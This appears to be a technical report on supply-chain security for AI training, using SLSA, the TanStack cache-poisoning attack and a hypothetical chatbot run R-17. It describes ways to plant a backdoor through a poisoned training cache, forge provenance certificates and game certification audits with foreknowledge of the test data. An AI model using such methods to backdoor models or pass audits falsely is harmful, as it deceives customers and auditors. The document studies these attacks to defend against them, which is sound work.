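The platform must isolate builds from each other, even within one project. SLSA's *Producing artifacts*, from an earlier version of the specification, requires each build to start in a fresh environment. It also prohibits builds running at the same time from altering each other's memory, and any build from putting false entries into a cache that another build uses. A build must give the same output whether or not it uses the cache.

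The platform must also keep its signing secrets out of reach of the build steps, which are the commands that the project defines. Level 2 requires only that the platform have some control, however weak, to stop a project from tampering with the record. At Level 3, the platform must generate or verify every field itself, in a part of the system that the build steps cannot touch.

One exception is that, even at Level 3, the build steps may supply the names and digests of the files they produce. The platform certifies which build produced a file, but the file may still be malicious if the build was. According to the specification, Level 3 ensures that a well-intentioned build runs securely but does not stop a project from running a risky one.

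According to SLSA, a customer at Level 2 has to trust every developer who can influence the build, while a customer at Level 3 trusts the platform instead. On GitHub, projects reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so their customers depend on whoever controls the shared workflow.

### Did the attack defeat Level 3?

On the day of the attack, Kurmi wrote that the compromised packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance and called this an extremely rare escalation. Several other reports made the same claim. If the claim were right, the attacker would have beaten the highest build level SLSA defines.

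SLSA's maintainers reply that the certificates were cryptographically valid but the platform behind them met only Level 2. The attacker altered another build's cache, obtained the signing identity from inside a build, and used one build to influence a later one. Level 3 forbids all three. The maintainers think a Level 3 platform would have blocked the attack at the cache.

The maintainers have an interest in saying that the victim had not met their standard, but they had classified npm's certificates this way three years before the attack. SLSA's *Bringing improved supply chain security to the Node.js ecosystem* (May 2023) rated npm's built-in provenance at Level 2 and announced an optional Level 3 builder, which runs the build and the signing in separate virtual machines. GitHub's documentation page *Artifact attestations*, which predates the attack, likewise rates GitHub's own certificates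 at Level 2 unless the project also uses a shared workflow.

GitHub did not stop less trusted workflows from modifying the shared cache until June 2026, which is also direct evidence that the platform lacked the required isolation in May. The claim that the attack defeated Level 3 therefore looks wrong, at least as the specification defines that level.

Some projects with a Level 3 label might still have been vulnerable. GitHub's documentation presented shared workflows as a way to reach Level 3 at a time when untrusted jobs could still write to the cache. Suppose TanStack had used such a workflow, with signing on a separate machine, but had still loaded components from the shared cache. The malware could not have reached the signing identity, but it could have altered the package during the build, and the separate machine would then have signed it. This is an inference, since nobody has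 reported such a case, but it suggests that a customer should ask about caches even when a supplier claims Level 3.

The certificate alone doesn't show which level a platform meets. According to an early draft of the specification, a platform may claim Level 3, but under SLSA consumers decide whether to trust that claim. The slides for *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a talk for practitioners, give a practical test of whether someone in full control of a build job could still obtain a certificate that customers trust. TanStack's process clearly fails this test. Taken literally, though, the test is stricter than the specification. Under SLSA, an attacker who controls the code inside a trusted builder can still obtain a certificate that meets the rules. Level 3 adds the requirement that the attacker cannot get in through another build, take the signing key or corrupt later builds.

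### Evidence and policy

SLSA's maintainers separate evidence from policy. A certificate is evidence of which builder ran and which source and settings it used. A policy is a customer's set of rules for deciding whether that build is good enough. GitHub makes the same distinction and tells users that they must define their own criteria.

The distinction helps to locate the failure. The evidence was accurate, so better signatures would not have helped. Whether a policy would have helped depends on the rule. The results below are inferences from the facts of the attack, and they assume that TanStack's earlier releases went through the same workflow:

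| Rule a customer might apply | Malicious versions | Earlier genuine releases |
|---|---|---|
| The signature is valid | Accepted | Accepted |
| The builder, repository and workflow are the expected ones | Accepted | Accepted |
| The builder meets Level 3 | Refused | Refused |
| The run that published the package succeeded | Refused | Accepted |

Requiring Level 3 would have kept the malware out, but only by excluding TanStack altogether. A customer who needed the libraries would probably have made an exception for them, which would have let the malware in.

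Only the last rule separates the malicious versions from the genuine ones. However, SLSA notes that the standard tools for checking certificates do not check whether the run succeeded. GitHub had this information, but customers' tools did not use it. A policy can apply the rule only if someone records the run's result and passes it on.

Version 1.2 of SLSA adds evidence about the source code, such as whether someone reviewed a change before the project accepted it. A customer can require this evidence together with the build certificate, which makes it harder for an attacker to get malicious code into the repository. It would probably have made no difference in the TanStack attack, because the changes that started the two release runs were genuine and the malware came from the cache.

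### What would have helped

Isolated caches would have stopped the attack before it reached the release job. TanStack afterwards switched off its caches, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*, and replaced the risky trigger. GitHub's June change applies the restriction across the platform, which matters more because many projects will never review their own workflows. TanStack admits it had not audited its use of the trigger, although the trigger was long known to be dangerous.

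Keeping the publishing identity out of the build's reach would also have stopped this attack. The malware broke the tests, so the workflow skipped its publishing step, and the malware would have had no other way to publish without the token. The project was lucky that the malware broke the tests. TanStack observes that a more careful attacker could have left them intact and published unnoticed for hours longer.

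An alert on packages published by failed runs would have depended on the same luck, because if the attacker had not broken the tests, the runs would have succeeded and the alert would not have fired. SLSA estimates that such an alert would have revealed the attack within minutes and could have shortened the exposure by hours. The second estimate seems high. TanStack had no alerts of its own, but an outside researcher publicly reported the malware at about 19:50, half an hour after the first versions appeared, so an alert could have sped up detection by at most half an hour. Much of the later delay came from npm's rules, which don't let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to wait for npm's security team to remove the files.

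Human approval can block a malicious release even if the attacker makes no mistakes. TanStack points out that once a project has set up token-based publishing, nobody reviews individual releases. In May 2026, npm introduced an option that holds each new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, so a stolen token alone is not enough to publish. A maintainer who saw 42 unexpected packages waiting after a failed run would have had good reason to refuse them. However, GitHub describes the option as voluntary.

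Independent rebuilds would have helped customers even if TanStack had changed nothing. A rebuilder takes the same source code, builds the package on its own computers and publishes the result separately. It does not share the original project's cache, so its version of the TanStack packages would have been clean. Customers can download the rebuilt package instead of the original. If the build is reproducible, meaning it produces identical bytes each time, they can also compare the two packages and treat any difference as a warning. Rebuilding doesn't protect against malicious source code, because the rebuilt package would be malicious too.

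Customers could also have waited before installing new releases. Someone publicly identified the TanStack malware within an hour, so a delay of even one day would have protected most customers. Since July 2026, GitHub's tool for updating a project's components has held back routine updates until a release is three days old. Waiting only works if somebody else examines new releases in the meantime.

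### The same weakness in a training run

Nobody has reported an attack of this kind on a certified training run, so the implications for R-17 are an inference. A training job has the same weakness if it shares a cache with less trusted jobs and can access the signing identity.

Suppose the supplier's training platform keeps a cache of compiled libraries and prepared data, and outside contractors run small test jobs on the same platform. One contractor's job leaves an altered data-loading library in the cache. On 12 November, R-17 starts from the approved container image, then loads this library from the cache to save time. The library adds a few hundred examples to the training data while loading it, and the chatbot learns a backdoor from them.

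An auditor who checked every field of R-17's certificate would find no mismatch, because no field covers the library from the cache. The commit would still be 41c7e9d2, the container image would still have digest 07f4d6ea, and the four dataset files would still match the root a93d0f26. The output model would now have a backdoor, but the certificate would contain the correct digest of that model.

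The most direct remedy is to let only trusted jobs write to any cache that a training run reads. The platform could also record the digest of everything a run loads from a cache, so that an auditor could compare the library's digest with that of the official release. Even at Level 3, SLSA requires only a best effort at recording all the components a build used, so a supplier that wants complete records for its training runs has to ask for more than that.

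It would be worse if code inside the training job could use the signing key, TP-3. An attacker could then sign a certificate for a run that never took place, with any dataset root and model digest they liked. A separate signing service prevents this only if it collects the fields itself. If it signs whatever text the training job sends, an attacker who controls the job can get the same false certificate without stealing the key.

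Alerts are fairly easy to adapt to training. R-17's event log should end with an entry for writing the output model, so the platform could raise an alarm whenever a model appears on the download server without a matching completed run. Rebuilds can be adapted only in part, because repeating a training run generally gives different weights. But the container image and the libraries are ordinary software that an independent party could rebuild. In this example, comparing the rebuilt library with the cached copy would reveal the alteration, provided the library builds reproducibly.

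The supplier could also be a victim of an attack like the TanStack one. If one of its engineers installed an infected package, the attacker could steal the passwords and keys stored on the engineer's computer. If those included a login for the training platform, the attacker could start a run under the engineer's name, and the platform would issue a valid certificate for it.

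## Turning certificates into admission decisions

A signed certificate keeps a bad model out of service only if a policy gate checks the certificate when someone tries to use the model. Tan and colleagues propose such a gate for the training, fine-tuning and deployment of language models. R-17's supplier would face this check twice, when it brings in the base model and when it deploys the finished chatbot.

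The gate takes in two sets of claims. The training claims are the six groups that R-17's certificate follows, from the data to the run metadata. The release claims describe how someone can safely use the result:

- Identity: name, version, digest and, optionally, the signer
- File format: whether loading the file can run code
- Embedded code: whether the model comes with its own converters or loaders
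- Scan results: findings of malware and package scanners, with tool versions
- Tests: a summary of basic checks, with digests
- Permissions: the network, file and processor access that the model needs

The gate first checks the form of the claims and the file format. It checks the format before opening the model because some formats run code on loading, which could compromise the gate. Next, it verifies any signatures and provenance records, then scans the files. For risky models, it can also use reports from tools that monitor a running model for behavior such as attempts to contact outside servers.

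The gate allows, quarantines or blocks each model and records why. Quarantine is for models with too little evidence. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and comes in an unsafe format. The gate holds it and lists remedies, such as repackaging the model or supplying provenance. If the model then makes unexpected network connections in a sandbox, the gate blocks it. Without quarantine, a gate would have to either refuse every unsigned model on the open hubs or let them all in.

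This design has an evaluation plan but no results. The plan is to test the gate on a compromised package, malicious models from a hub and models with backdoors, and to measure delays, false alarms and the work that quarantine creates for people.

### A rule set for R-17

A small rule set for putting R-17 into service might look like this:

| Rule | If it fails |
|---|---|
| 1. Loading the model files cannot run code | Block |
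| 2. Key TP-3 signed the certificate | Block; quarantine if there is no signature |
| 3. The model's digest matches the certificate | Block |
| 4. The certificate has digests for the base model, dataset, code, container image and settings | Quarantine |
| 5. The event log is intact and ends with the output model | Block |
| 6. The supplier's test team signed a passing result for this digest | Quarantine |

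If several rules fail, the strictest outcome applies. If a check cannot finish, the gate quarantines the model. Rule 5 reflects the TanStack attack, in which the malicious packages came from runs that had failed.

Now take three certificates for the same model. The complete one passes all six rules, and the gate allows the chatbot into service.

Another certificate lacks the dataset digest. Its signature is valid and the model matches, but rule 4 fails, so the gate quarantines the model. An engineer cannot type in the missing value, because that would break the signature. But the first entry of R-17's event log contains the dataset root. A reviewer can read it there, recompute the chain up to 6b1e34f9, and ask the platform to issue a corrected certificate.

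The last certificate has every field of the complete one, and all its digests match, but the gate blocks it under rule 2 because an engineer signed it with a personal key. The engineer may have meant well, and perhaps the platform's signing service was down. But the certificate is only the engineer's account of the run, and anyone with access to the files could have written it.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, measured how much such details matter. They built a gate that decides whether earlier test results still count for a new release, and tried three versions of it on nine manipulated or faulty releases:

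| Version of the gate | What it checks | Releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Planner-trusting | Every test that the pipeline scheduled has passed | 1 of 9 |
| Signature-only | Every required test has a signed, passing result, under the current policy | 3 of 9 |
| Full | Also who signed, for which inputs and which deployment, and how long ago | 8 of 9 |

The signature-only gate accepted a robustness result that the model's own developers had signed, and a fairness result for an older dataset. The full gate rejected both, and it checked nine results in less than a millisecond.

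All three versions let the ninth release through. Its fairness test depended on a file defining the population groups, and someone had changed that file. Because the policy did not list the file as an input, the old result still looked valid.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla measured how common such omissions are in 38,083 commits from 714 public projects that use DVC, a tool that reruns a pipeline step only if one of its listed inputs has changed. In 3.3% of commits, DVC's rule would have skipped a step whose code or configuration had changed, and 31% of projects had this problem at least once. The researchers checked 40 cases by hand and found that an input was missing from the list in 36. In 14 of those, the change plausibly affected the output.

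One case comes from the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois, whose model produces initial property values for homes. In January 2024 someone changed a line in the script that computes how evenly the model values homes. The script was not listed as an input, so DVC would have kept the old statistics. The maintainers added the scripts to the input lists in August, and the problem did not recur in the next 141 commits.

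Software can do most of this listing. When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla automatically added the code that each step imports, the share of affected commits fell from 3.3% to 0.4%, while the share of steps to rerun rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%. For rule 6, R-17's test result should therefore include digests of the test questions, the scoring script and its libraries, and a tool should compile the list.

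### Every route to deployment

A gate has no effect on a model that reaches users by another route. *Kube-Policies BinauthZ* describes how Block, a financial technology company, deals with this in Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. Kubernetes offers many ways to start a program, but all of them eventually create a pod, the unit that actually runs, so Block checks signatures there. If the check takes longer than ten seconds, the pod does not start. The gate caches refusals for missing or invalid signatures but not those caused by network faults, so a legitimate program blocked by a fault can start on the next attempt.

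Even this check can miss models, because the weights often arrive after the pod has started. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined four delivery routes in KServe, a widely used model-serving platform. The model is part of what the gate approves in two of them, but in the others, which include downloads from cloud storage and Hugging Face, KServe fetches the weights after the gate has decided. R-17's supplier could therefore have a strict gate for its serving software and still serve an altered chatbot from a storage bucket.

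Kliukovkin therefore proposes checking the model in the component that downloads it. In tests with a 140-gigabyte file, hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, while hashing afterwards added 53%. The proposal, which was under community review in July 2026, has two modes. In "enforce" mode, the model doesn't start if the check fails for any reason, including a missing signature, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. In "warn" mode, the model starts anyway and the platform reports the problem, which helps during a migration but gives no protection.

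Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a separate tool that verifies signed models inside a cluster. The tool uses labels to find the programs it should check, so an unlabelled program can also bypass verification.

Google closes side routes by tying access rights to the gate. *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the gate for Borg, the system that runs Google's services. A program on Borg needs a cryptographic identity to reach data or other services, and it gets one only after passing the policy check. R-17's supplier could likewise open its billing database only to servers that the gate has admitted. An engineer could still copy the weights to a laptop, but the copied model could not access the billing database.

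### Who may grant exceptions

Outages and urgent fixes sometimes require software that has not passed every check. At Google, developers can override the gate with an emergency flag, but they must give a reason. The system logs the reason with a snapshot of the code and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. Another process checks at least once a day for running programs that don't meet the current policy. Changing a policy requires a code review. For machine learning code that changes too quickly for human review before each deployment, Google uses other controls, which it does not name.

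Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* describes a similar override, a "breakglass" flag that lets a non-compliant program start and leaves an entry in the audit log. If the person who wants to deploy can also set the flag, the gate only records violations. Kliukovkin would let only administrators of the whole cluster relax the rules, because a careless team could otherwise switch off its own protection without anyone noticing.

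Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, recommend keeping the policy, the list of trusted signers and the signed statements in separate projects so that different people can control them. They report that Google began with a trial mode that only logged violations, and found that its operations staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now typically enforces the rules on new projects almost from the start.

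Someone outside the training team should grant exceptions for R-17. Each exception should be a signed record with a reason, an end date and one model digest, so that nobody can apply it to a different model.

### Recording a decision before acting on it

The gate also needs a reliable record of its own decisions, and it matters whether each decision is recorded before it is acted on. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes an AI agent, a program that acts through other software, which gets permission to refund 450 dollars and does so. A moment later the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of records. After the restart, the hash chain still verifies because losing the latest records only shortens it, and an auditor finds no trace of who allowed the refund.

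Two 2026 studies of agents reverse the order, so that the system stores the record before it releases the decision. The prototype in Beshane's *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) returns each decision with a signed receipt showing whether the record is safely in storage. In its fast mode, it does not wait for the disk, and the receipt marks the record as not durable. In two stricter modes, it waits until the operating system confirms the write. If a write fails, the prototype stops, because carrying on would leave a gap in the numbering. After a restart, it discards an incomplete last record but rejects gaps and damaged records.

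Waiting for the disk makes handling requests much slower. With four parallel workers, the fast mode handled 27,193 requests a second at a median of 0.14 milliseconds each, while the strict modes handled about 242 a second at 16 milliseconds.

Shaw tested a similar design, a service called Oathpost, under live failures. Oathpost writes each decision to a hash chain in a database before answering, and returns an error if the write fails. Shaw used 13 kinds of fault to crash, freeze, slow and cut off its components and fill up its storage. Over 70 runs, clients sent 155,946 requests and received 125,112 decisions. A separate program checked the decisions clients had received against the chain and found none missing from it.

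To confirm that this program could detect a loss, Shaw set the database to report records as saved before they reached the disk. Crashes then erased seven decisions across five runs, but every chain still passed verification.

Writing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. One customer's chain could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second while answering 99% of requests within half a second. These figures come from a single laptop, and Shaw wrote both the service and the program that checked it.

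A recorded decision does not show that the action took place. In 287 cases the chain contained a decision that never reached the client, and another 4,548 answers arrived after the two-second limit at which Oathpost's client software stops waiting. When no answer arrives in time, the software by default lets the action go ahead and notes the gap, so customers who want a strict guarantee have to change this setting.

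Writing durable records adds little time to training. R-17's 1,200 steps took 11 hours and 40 minutes, or 35 seconds each. Even at 16 milliseconds per record, a durable entry for every step would add only 19 seconds to the run, and the gate makes perhaps a few decisions a day.

Stopping training whenever the record is unavailable could cost much more, since a long outage would leave expensive processors idle. But the supplier can discard an unreleased model, while a refund is hard to take back. The supplier could therefore let training continue through an outage, mark the gap in the log and have the gate quarantine the result. The strict rule would then apply at release, when the gate would admit nothing until its decision is stored. The deployment system should also log when the chatbot goes live, because the gate's record shows only that it gave permission.

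### When a true test result proves little

Rule 6 relies on a test result, and even a genuine result can be a poor guide to how the chatbot will serve customers. In one experiment in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, a provider that knew the audit data in advance passed with over 99% accuracy, but its model scored below 30% on fresh examples of the same kind. Common statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data did not reliably expose the problem.

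The study examined nine published schemes for certifying a model's accuracy, fairness or privacy without revealing the model, and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six are vulnerable as described. The other three do not specify when the provider sees the audit data, but suggest using public datasets, which a provider could know in advance. One of the six certifies privacy and has no audit dataset, but is vulnerable because the provider chooses the training data.

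The remedy is again a matter of order. The provider first commits to a model, and only then does the auditor draw test data, independently of the model and its training data. This also makes it possible to calculate how far to trust a pass. Let t be the acceptable error rate, d a safety margin and n the number of fresh examples. The auditor passes the model if its measured error rate is at most t + d. The chance of failing a model whose true error rate is within t is then at most

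2 × e^(−2nd²)

and the same limit applies to the chance of passing a model whose true error rate is above t + 2d.

Suppose R-17's auditor tolerates a 5% error rate, allows a margin of 2 percentage points, and tests the chatbot on 10,000 fresh questions. The chatbot passes if it gets at most 7% of them wrong. A chatbot with a true error rate above 9% has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing. Halving the margin while keeping that chance as low takes four times as many questions.

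R-17's certificate already fixes the model's digest, so the auditor can draw the questions after receiving the certificate. A stronger rule 6 would require someone outside the supplier to choose the questions after the platform issued the certificate. Each audit would need new questions, because a supplier that has seen the old ones can prepare its next model for them. The calculation also assumes that the audit questions resemble those customers will ask, so it would no longer hold if, for example, a new tariff changed what customers ask.

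This remedy does not work for the privacy scheme, where the provider must supply the training data. The study suggests that each person in a dataset could sign their own record so that an auditor could confirm where the data came from, but it leaves open how to do this efficiently.

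## Who may write, sign and read the record: the AIBoMGen training platform

R-17's gate admits a model only if its certificate was signed with key TP-3. This rule gives little protection if an engineer can use TP-3 or decide what is signed with it. *AIBoMGen*, a prototype from Ghent University, prevents the developer from doing either. Its training platform runs the job, computes the digests and signs the certificate, and the developer supplies only the inputs.

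### Who fills in the inventory

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. An AI bill of materials also lists the datasets, the base model, the training settings and the software environment. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standards for such lists, now have fields for AI, but few developers use them. In a survey that *AIBoMGen* cites, only about half of the respondents were familiar even with software bills of materials.

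Usually the developer fills in the list, or a tool compiles it from what the developer has published. The company Manifest Cyber proposed a list that covers a model's authors, architecture, datasets and intended uses, but has no digests or signatures. The tool ALOHA builds lists from information on Hugging Face. If a developer trained on one dataset and named another, ALOHA would repeat the false name. A platform that runs the training itself can instead record which files it loaded.

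### One job from submission to verification

Suppose R-17's supplier also wants a model that predicts next month's electricity demand from a table of past meter readings. The prototype could train this one, since it handles classification and regression on tables and images. The job would go through six steps:

1. An engineer logs in and sends the platform a dataset, a model file and settings such as the number of epochs (passes through the data).
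2. A scheduler queues the job and assigns it to a worker, one of the machines that train models.
3. The worker downloads the inputs and trains the model inside a container. Meanwhile it records the container image, the settings and the hardware use.
4. The worker hashes the inputs and outputs with SHA-256, lists the digests in an in-toto record and signs the record.
5. The worker writes the bill of materials, which refers to the in-toto record, and signs that too.
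6. The worker uploads everything to storage, where the engineer can fetch the model, its metrics and the bill of materials.

The engineer can then publish the bill of materials. A customer who receives it can upload it to the platform, which checks its signature and the in-toto record behind it. The customer can also have the platform check the record alone, compare one file with the record, or hash every listed file in storage. The last option doesn't require the customer to download the files, because the platform fetches them itself.

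In all four cases, however, the platform checks its own work, so an attacker who controlled it could make every check succeed. A careful customer should therefore hash the files on their own computer and check the signature there, using a public key from another source. Beshane's verifier for decision records enforces part of this, because it does not accept a key just because it came with the signature.

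### What the developer cannot do

The main restriction is that developers cannot run their own code on the workers. Each worker both trains models and signs records, so code running there could falsify a record before the worker signed it. Developers can send data, a model file and parameters, but they have no command-line access.

A model file can itself contain code, though. A model saved with Keras, a library used with the machine learning framework TensorFlow, can include a "Lambda layer" containing commands that run when a program loads the file. The platform therefore uses a safe loading mode, and its containers have no administrator rights and a read-only file system. The designers recommend checking whether TensorFlow still allows such code to run, and suggest Safetensors, a format that prevents it, as a further safeguard.

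Only the platform can write to storage. Developers access their own files through read-only links that expire after a set time. Anyone who has a link can use it, so an engineer who pastes one into a group chat shares the file until the link expires.

All requests go through one interface, where users log in with Microsoft's Azure service. *AIBoMGen* assigns responsibility for login attacks to the login provider, but that doesn't help the supplier if an attacker starts a run with a stolen login.

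These protections leave developers little freedom, because the prototype runs only approved workflows. It could not train R-17, which fine-tunes a language model with the supplier's own code, until the operators had vetted that workflow and added it. The designers also considered recording ordinary notebooks and scripts, but the platform could then have missed some steps. They describe the result as a reference architecture and do not intend it for production use. Isolation by the processor, which the next section covers, might later let users run their own code.

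R-17's platform has to be more permissive because it runs code that the supplier's engineers wrote. Three measures would recover part of the protection. The platform could accept only commits that a second engineer has reviewed. It could do the hashing and signing on a separate machine that the training code cannot reach. It could also cut the training machine off from the internet and supply all its data from storage that the recording machine controls. Otherwise, the code could download examples that never appear in the record.

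### The cost in time

The Ghent team tested the platform on one computer with a laptop processor, 32 gigabytes of memory and a mid-range graphics card:

| Epochs | Training, seconds | Certificate, seconds | Certificate as a share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.1 | 0.39 | 3.0% |
| 25 | 58.5 | 0.39 | 0.7% |
| 50 | 114.7 | 0.38 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 230.8 | 0.38 | 0.2% |

The fastest certificate took 0.35 seconds, for a run of 10 epochs. The time barely changes with the number of epochs because more epochs don't make the files larger, and the platform hashes them after training ends.

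These figures are a poor guide to large models, which take much longer to hash. As discussed under model signing, an ordinary processor may need nearly seven minutes to hash 100 gigabytes. If R-17's files were that large, hashing them would add about 1% to its 700-minute run. The conclusion that certificates add little overhead therefore probably holds for long runs, but the supplier is unlikely to get one in under a second.

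### Threats and gaps

*AIBoMGen* groups the threats to the platform into five classes:

| Threat class | Main defences | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Input tampering | Safe loading of model files; checks on the dataset's structure and content | Poisoned data in a valid format |
| Process tampering | Containers with few privileges; a compulsory record for every job | An attacker who breaks out of the container |
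| Artifact tampering | Digests, signatures and restricted storage | Forgeries by someone with the signing key |
| Access and authenticity attacks | Login at the interface | An attacker with a stolen login |
| Platform vulnerabilities | Regular scans of the container images for known flaws | Unknown flaws, which the evaluation leaves out of scope |

Better engineering of the platform would help less with poisoned data than with the other gaps. Suppose someone changes a few hundred meter readings so that the forecasting model underestimates demand on cold evenings. The table still has the right columns and plausible numbers, so the platform accepts it, trains on it and correctly records its digest. The designers suggest adding outside audits or AI-based tools to look for poisoned or biased data, but have not built this.

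Another weakness is that the platform signs everything for every user with one key pair. Anyone who stole the private key could forge certificates for any user. Once the theft became known, users would also have reason to doubt the genuine certificates.

The prototype also has no alerts for suspicious activity, so a theft might go unnoticed for a long time. The workers sign the certificates, so an attacker who broke out of a training container would already be on a signing machine. SLSA Level 3 forbids this arrangement for software builds. A separate signing service would be a bigger improvement than any of the stronger containers the paper suggests.

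### Dividing the work on R-17

The prototype separates the developer from the platform but doesn't say how to divide the work among the people who operate the platform. For R-17, some pairs of powers would be risky for one person to hold. Someone who could write records and use TP-3 could rewrite the event log, recompute its four chain values and sign the result. Someone who could start a run and approve its release could put a backdoored chatbot into service without anyone else's approval. Someone who could start runs and delete records could remove the evidence of a run afterwards.

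Beshane names the extreme case, an administrator who can replace the code, the keys, the logs and the verifier's configuration together, and makes no claim to defend against it. The supplier should therefore make sure that no single account has access to all four. One possible division is:

| Action | Who may do it | Who may not |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run | An engineer, from a reviewed commit | Anyone who will approve the release |
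| Write the record | The platform's recording service | Engineers and their training code |
| Sign with TP-3 | The signing service | Any person directly |
| Approve a release | Two people outside the training and platform teams | The engineer who started the run |
| Replace a key | Two people outside the training and platform teams | Platform administrators |
| Delete a record | Two people outside the training and platform teams, after the retention period | Anyone whose work the record describes |
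| Read the record | Engineers for their own runs; auditors for all runs | Other staff, unless they need it |

Four people could fill these roles: an engineer, a platform administrator, a security officer and a test lead. The last two would jointly approve releases, key changes and deletions. Even a small company could do this, but the two approvers could do a lot of damage if they colluded, and nothing could be released while either was on holiday.

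The recording service also needs its own rules. Beshane's prototype lets only one process at a time write to a set of records, which prevents two writers from assigning the same sequence number. But it accepts the names and times callers give it without checking them. R-17's platform should instead take the engineer's identity from the login and the time from its own clock.

A writer can also mislead by leaving things out. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, designed a ledger that tracks how residents' contributions change the AI systems used in city planning. Auditors can read this ledger but do not write to it. One risk Mushkani considers is that a maintainer records a change but omits the inconvenient contributions that led to it. To address this, Mushkani proposes that a community representative co-sign changes, or block deployment until the missing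 links are added.

The same could happen with R-17's tests. If the chatbot failed two safety tests and passed the third, an engineer could attach only the third result, and every signature would still be valid. The test team itself should therefore write its results into the record, including the failures, and the gate should check all of them.

### Keeping and replacing the key

*AIBoMGen* suggests storing signing keys in hardware security modules. An intruder in the signing service could then no longer copy TP-3 but could still use the module to sign. Comparing the number of signatures with the number of finished runs can help detect this. If the platform finished 30 runs in November and the module made 31 signatures, the extra one needs an explanation. The signature count should come from the module and the list of runs from the scheduler, so that an intruder would have to falsify both.

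The paper also proposes that in a production system, each organisation could control its own signing key and register the public half with the platform. A stolen key would then affect only one organisation. But the platform is supposed to check these organisations, and a dishonest one could use its key to sign a record of a run that never took place. It would be safer to require two signatures, one by the organisation to accept responsibility for the run and one by the platform to confirm what it observed. The platform could still use a different key for each organisation to limit the damage from a theft.

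Planned replacement, or rotation, of TP-3 could work as follows:

1. The security module generates a new key, TP-4.
2. Two authorised people check TP-4's public key and sign a notice that gives its start date.
3. The supplier sends the notice to verifiers by a route that doesn't depend on the download server.
4. On the start date, the signing service switches to TP-4, and the module destroys TP-3's private key.
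5. Verifiers keep TP-3's public key so that they can still check R-17's certificate, but reject it for runs after that date.

TP-3 could also sign the notice, which would make a planned change easier to verify. But that signature alone should never be enough, because a thief could use TP-3 to introduce their own key. The theft would also make step 5 unsafe, since the thief could backdate a forged certificate. Beshane leaves rotation and revocation to future work, and rotation is only a recommendation in the Ghent prototype.

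### Approval by two people

If a release needs two approvals, one stolen login or one dishonest employee can't approve it alone. Each approver should sign a statement that contains R-17's output digest, f87a20cd. If they approved only "the latest chatbot", an engineer could replace the model after the first approval. The gate should also check that the approvals come from different people, because one person may have both a laptop key and a backup key.

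The second approval adds little if the second approver just trusts the first. In R-17's case, the test lead could check the test results while the security officer checks the event log and the list of approved code. An error in one check would then not necessarily carry over to the other.

Approval by two people is too slow for routine signatures, because runs can finish at any hour (R-17 finished at 19:40). The signing service should sign automatically, and two people should be needed only to replace or back up a key or to change which program may use it. Many security modules support this with smart cards, for example by requiring any two cards from a set of three. The supplier can then lose one card and still control the module, and a thief can't use one card alone.

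### Digests that give away secrets

Anyone who can read a certificate can guess a file's contents, hash the guess and compare the result with the hash in the certificate. For R-17's settings file, a competitor might consider 4 optimizers, 50 learning rates, 3 schedules and 10 batch sizes, which makes 6,000 combinations. Engineers often choose small random seeds, so the competitor might try the first 1,000 for each combination. If the competitor knows the file's layout, an ordinary computer can hash all 6 million candidates in seconds and find the one that matches d25c98b0.

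A random 32-bit seed would raise the number of candidates to about 26 trillion. A graphics processor can compute a billion hashes a second, so it could try them all in about seven hours. Beshane gives the same warning about decision records.

A salted commitment, the remedy mentioned earlier, prevents this. The platform generates a random value r of 256 bits, the salt, and puts the following value into the certificate, where m is the settings file:

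c = H(r || m)

To test a guess about m, the competitor would also have to guess r, which is infeasible. The supplier gives an auditor both m and r, and the auditor recomputes c from them. The supplier can't later present different settings, because that would require finding two inputs with the same digest.

Each field needs its own salt. If R-17's settings and dataset shared a salt, an auditor who received it to check the settings could also use it to test guesses about the dataset. The platform has to store the salts as carefully as the files, since nobody can check a commitment without its salt.

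Merkle trees have a similar leak. The inclusion proof for R-17's billing file contains L4, the digest of the refusals file. An auditor who receives it could hash public lists of dangerous requests to find out whether the supplier simply copied one. Computing L4 as H(r4 || F4), with a separate salt r4, prevents this. The digest of the output model should stay unsalted, because every customer needs to check their own copy against it.

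Salts can also help with deletion. Suppose a customer asks the supplier to erase their billing complaint, and the dataset tree has a separate leaf for each complaint. The supplier can delete the text and its salt but leave the digest in the tree. Inclusion proofs for the other complaints still work, and nobody can use the digest to test guesses about what the customer wrote. However, the trained model might have memorised the complaint, and whether the remaining digest counts as personal data is a legal question.

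Mushkani likewise proposes storing sensitive material outside the ledger, under controlled access, and recording only its hash. But auditors who can't get the material can't verify it, so the supplier has to decide in advance which auditors will receive the files and salts.

### What outside evaluators may read and publish

At the leading AI companies, contracts determine what outsiders can read and what they can tell the public. The agreements excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything. One excerpt also made the agreement's terms confidential, which would make it hard for an evaluator to explain the limits of its work.

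OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their terms in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors.

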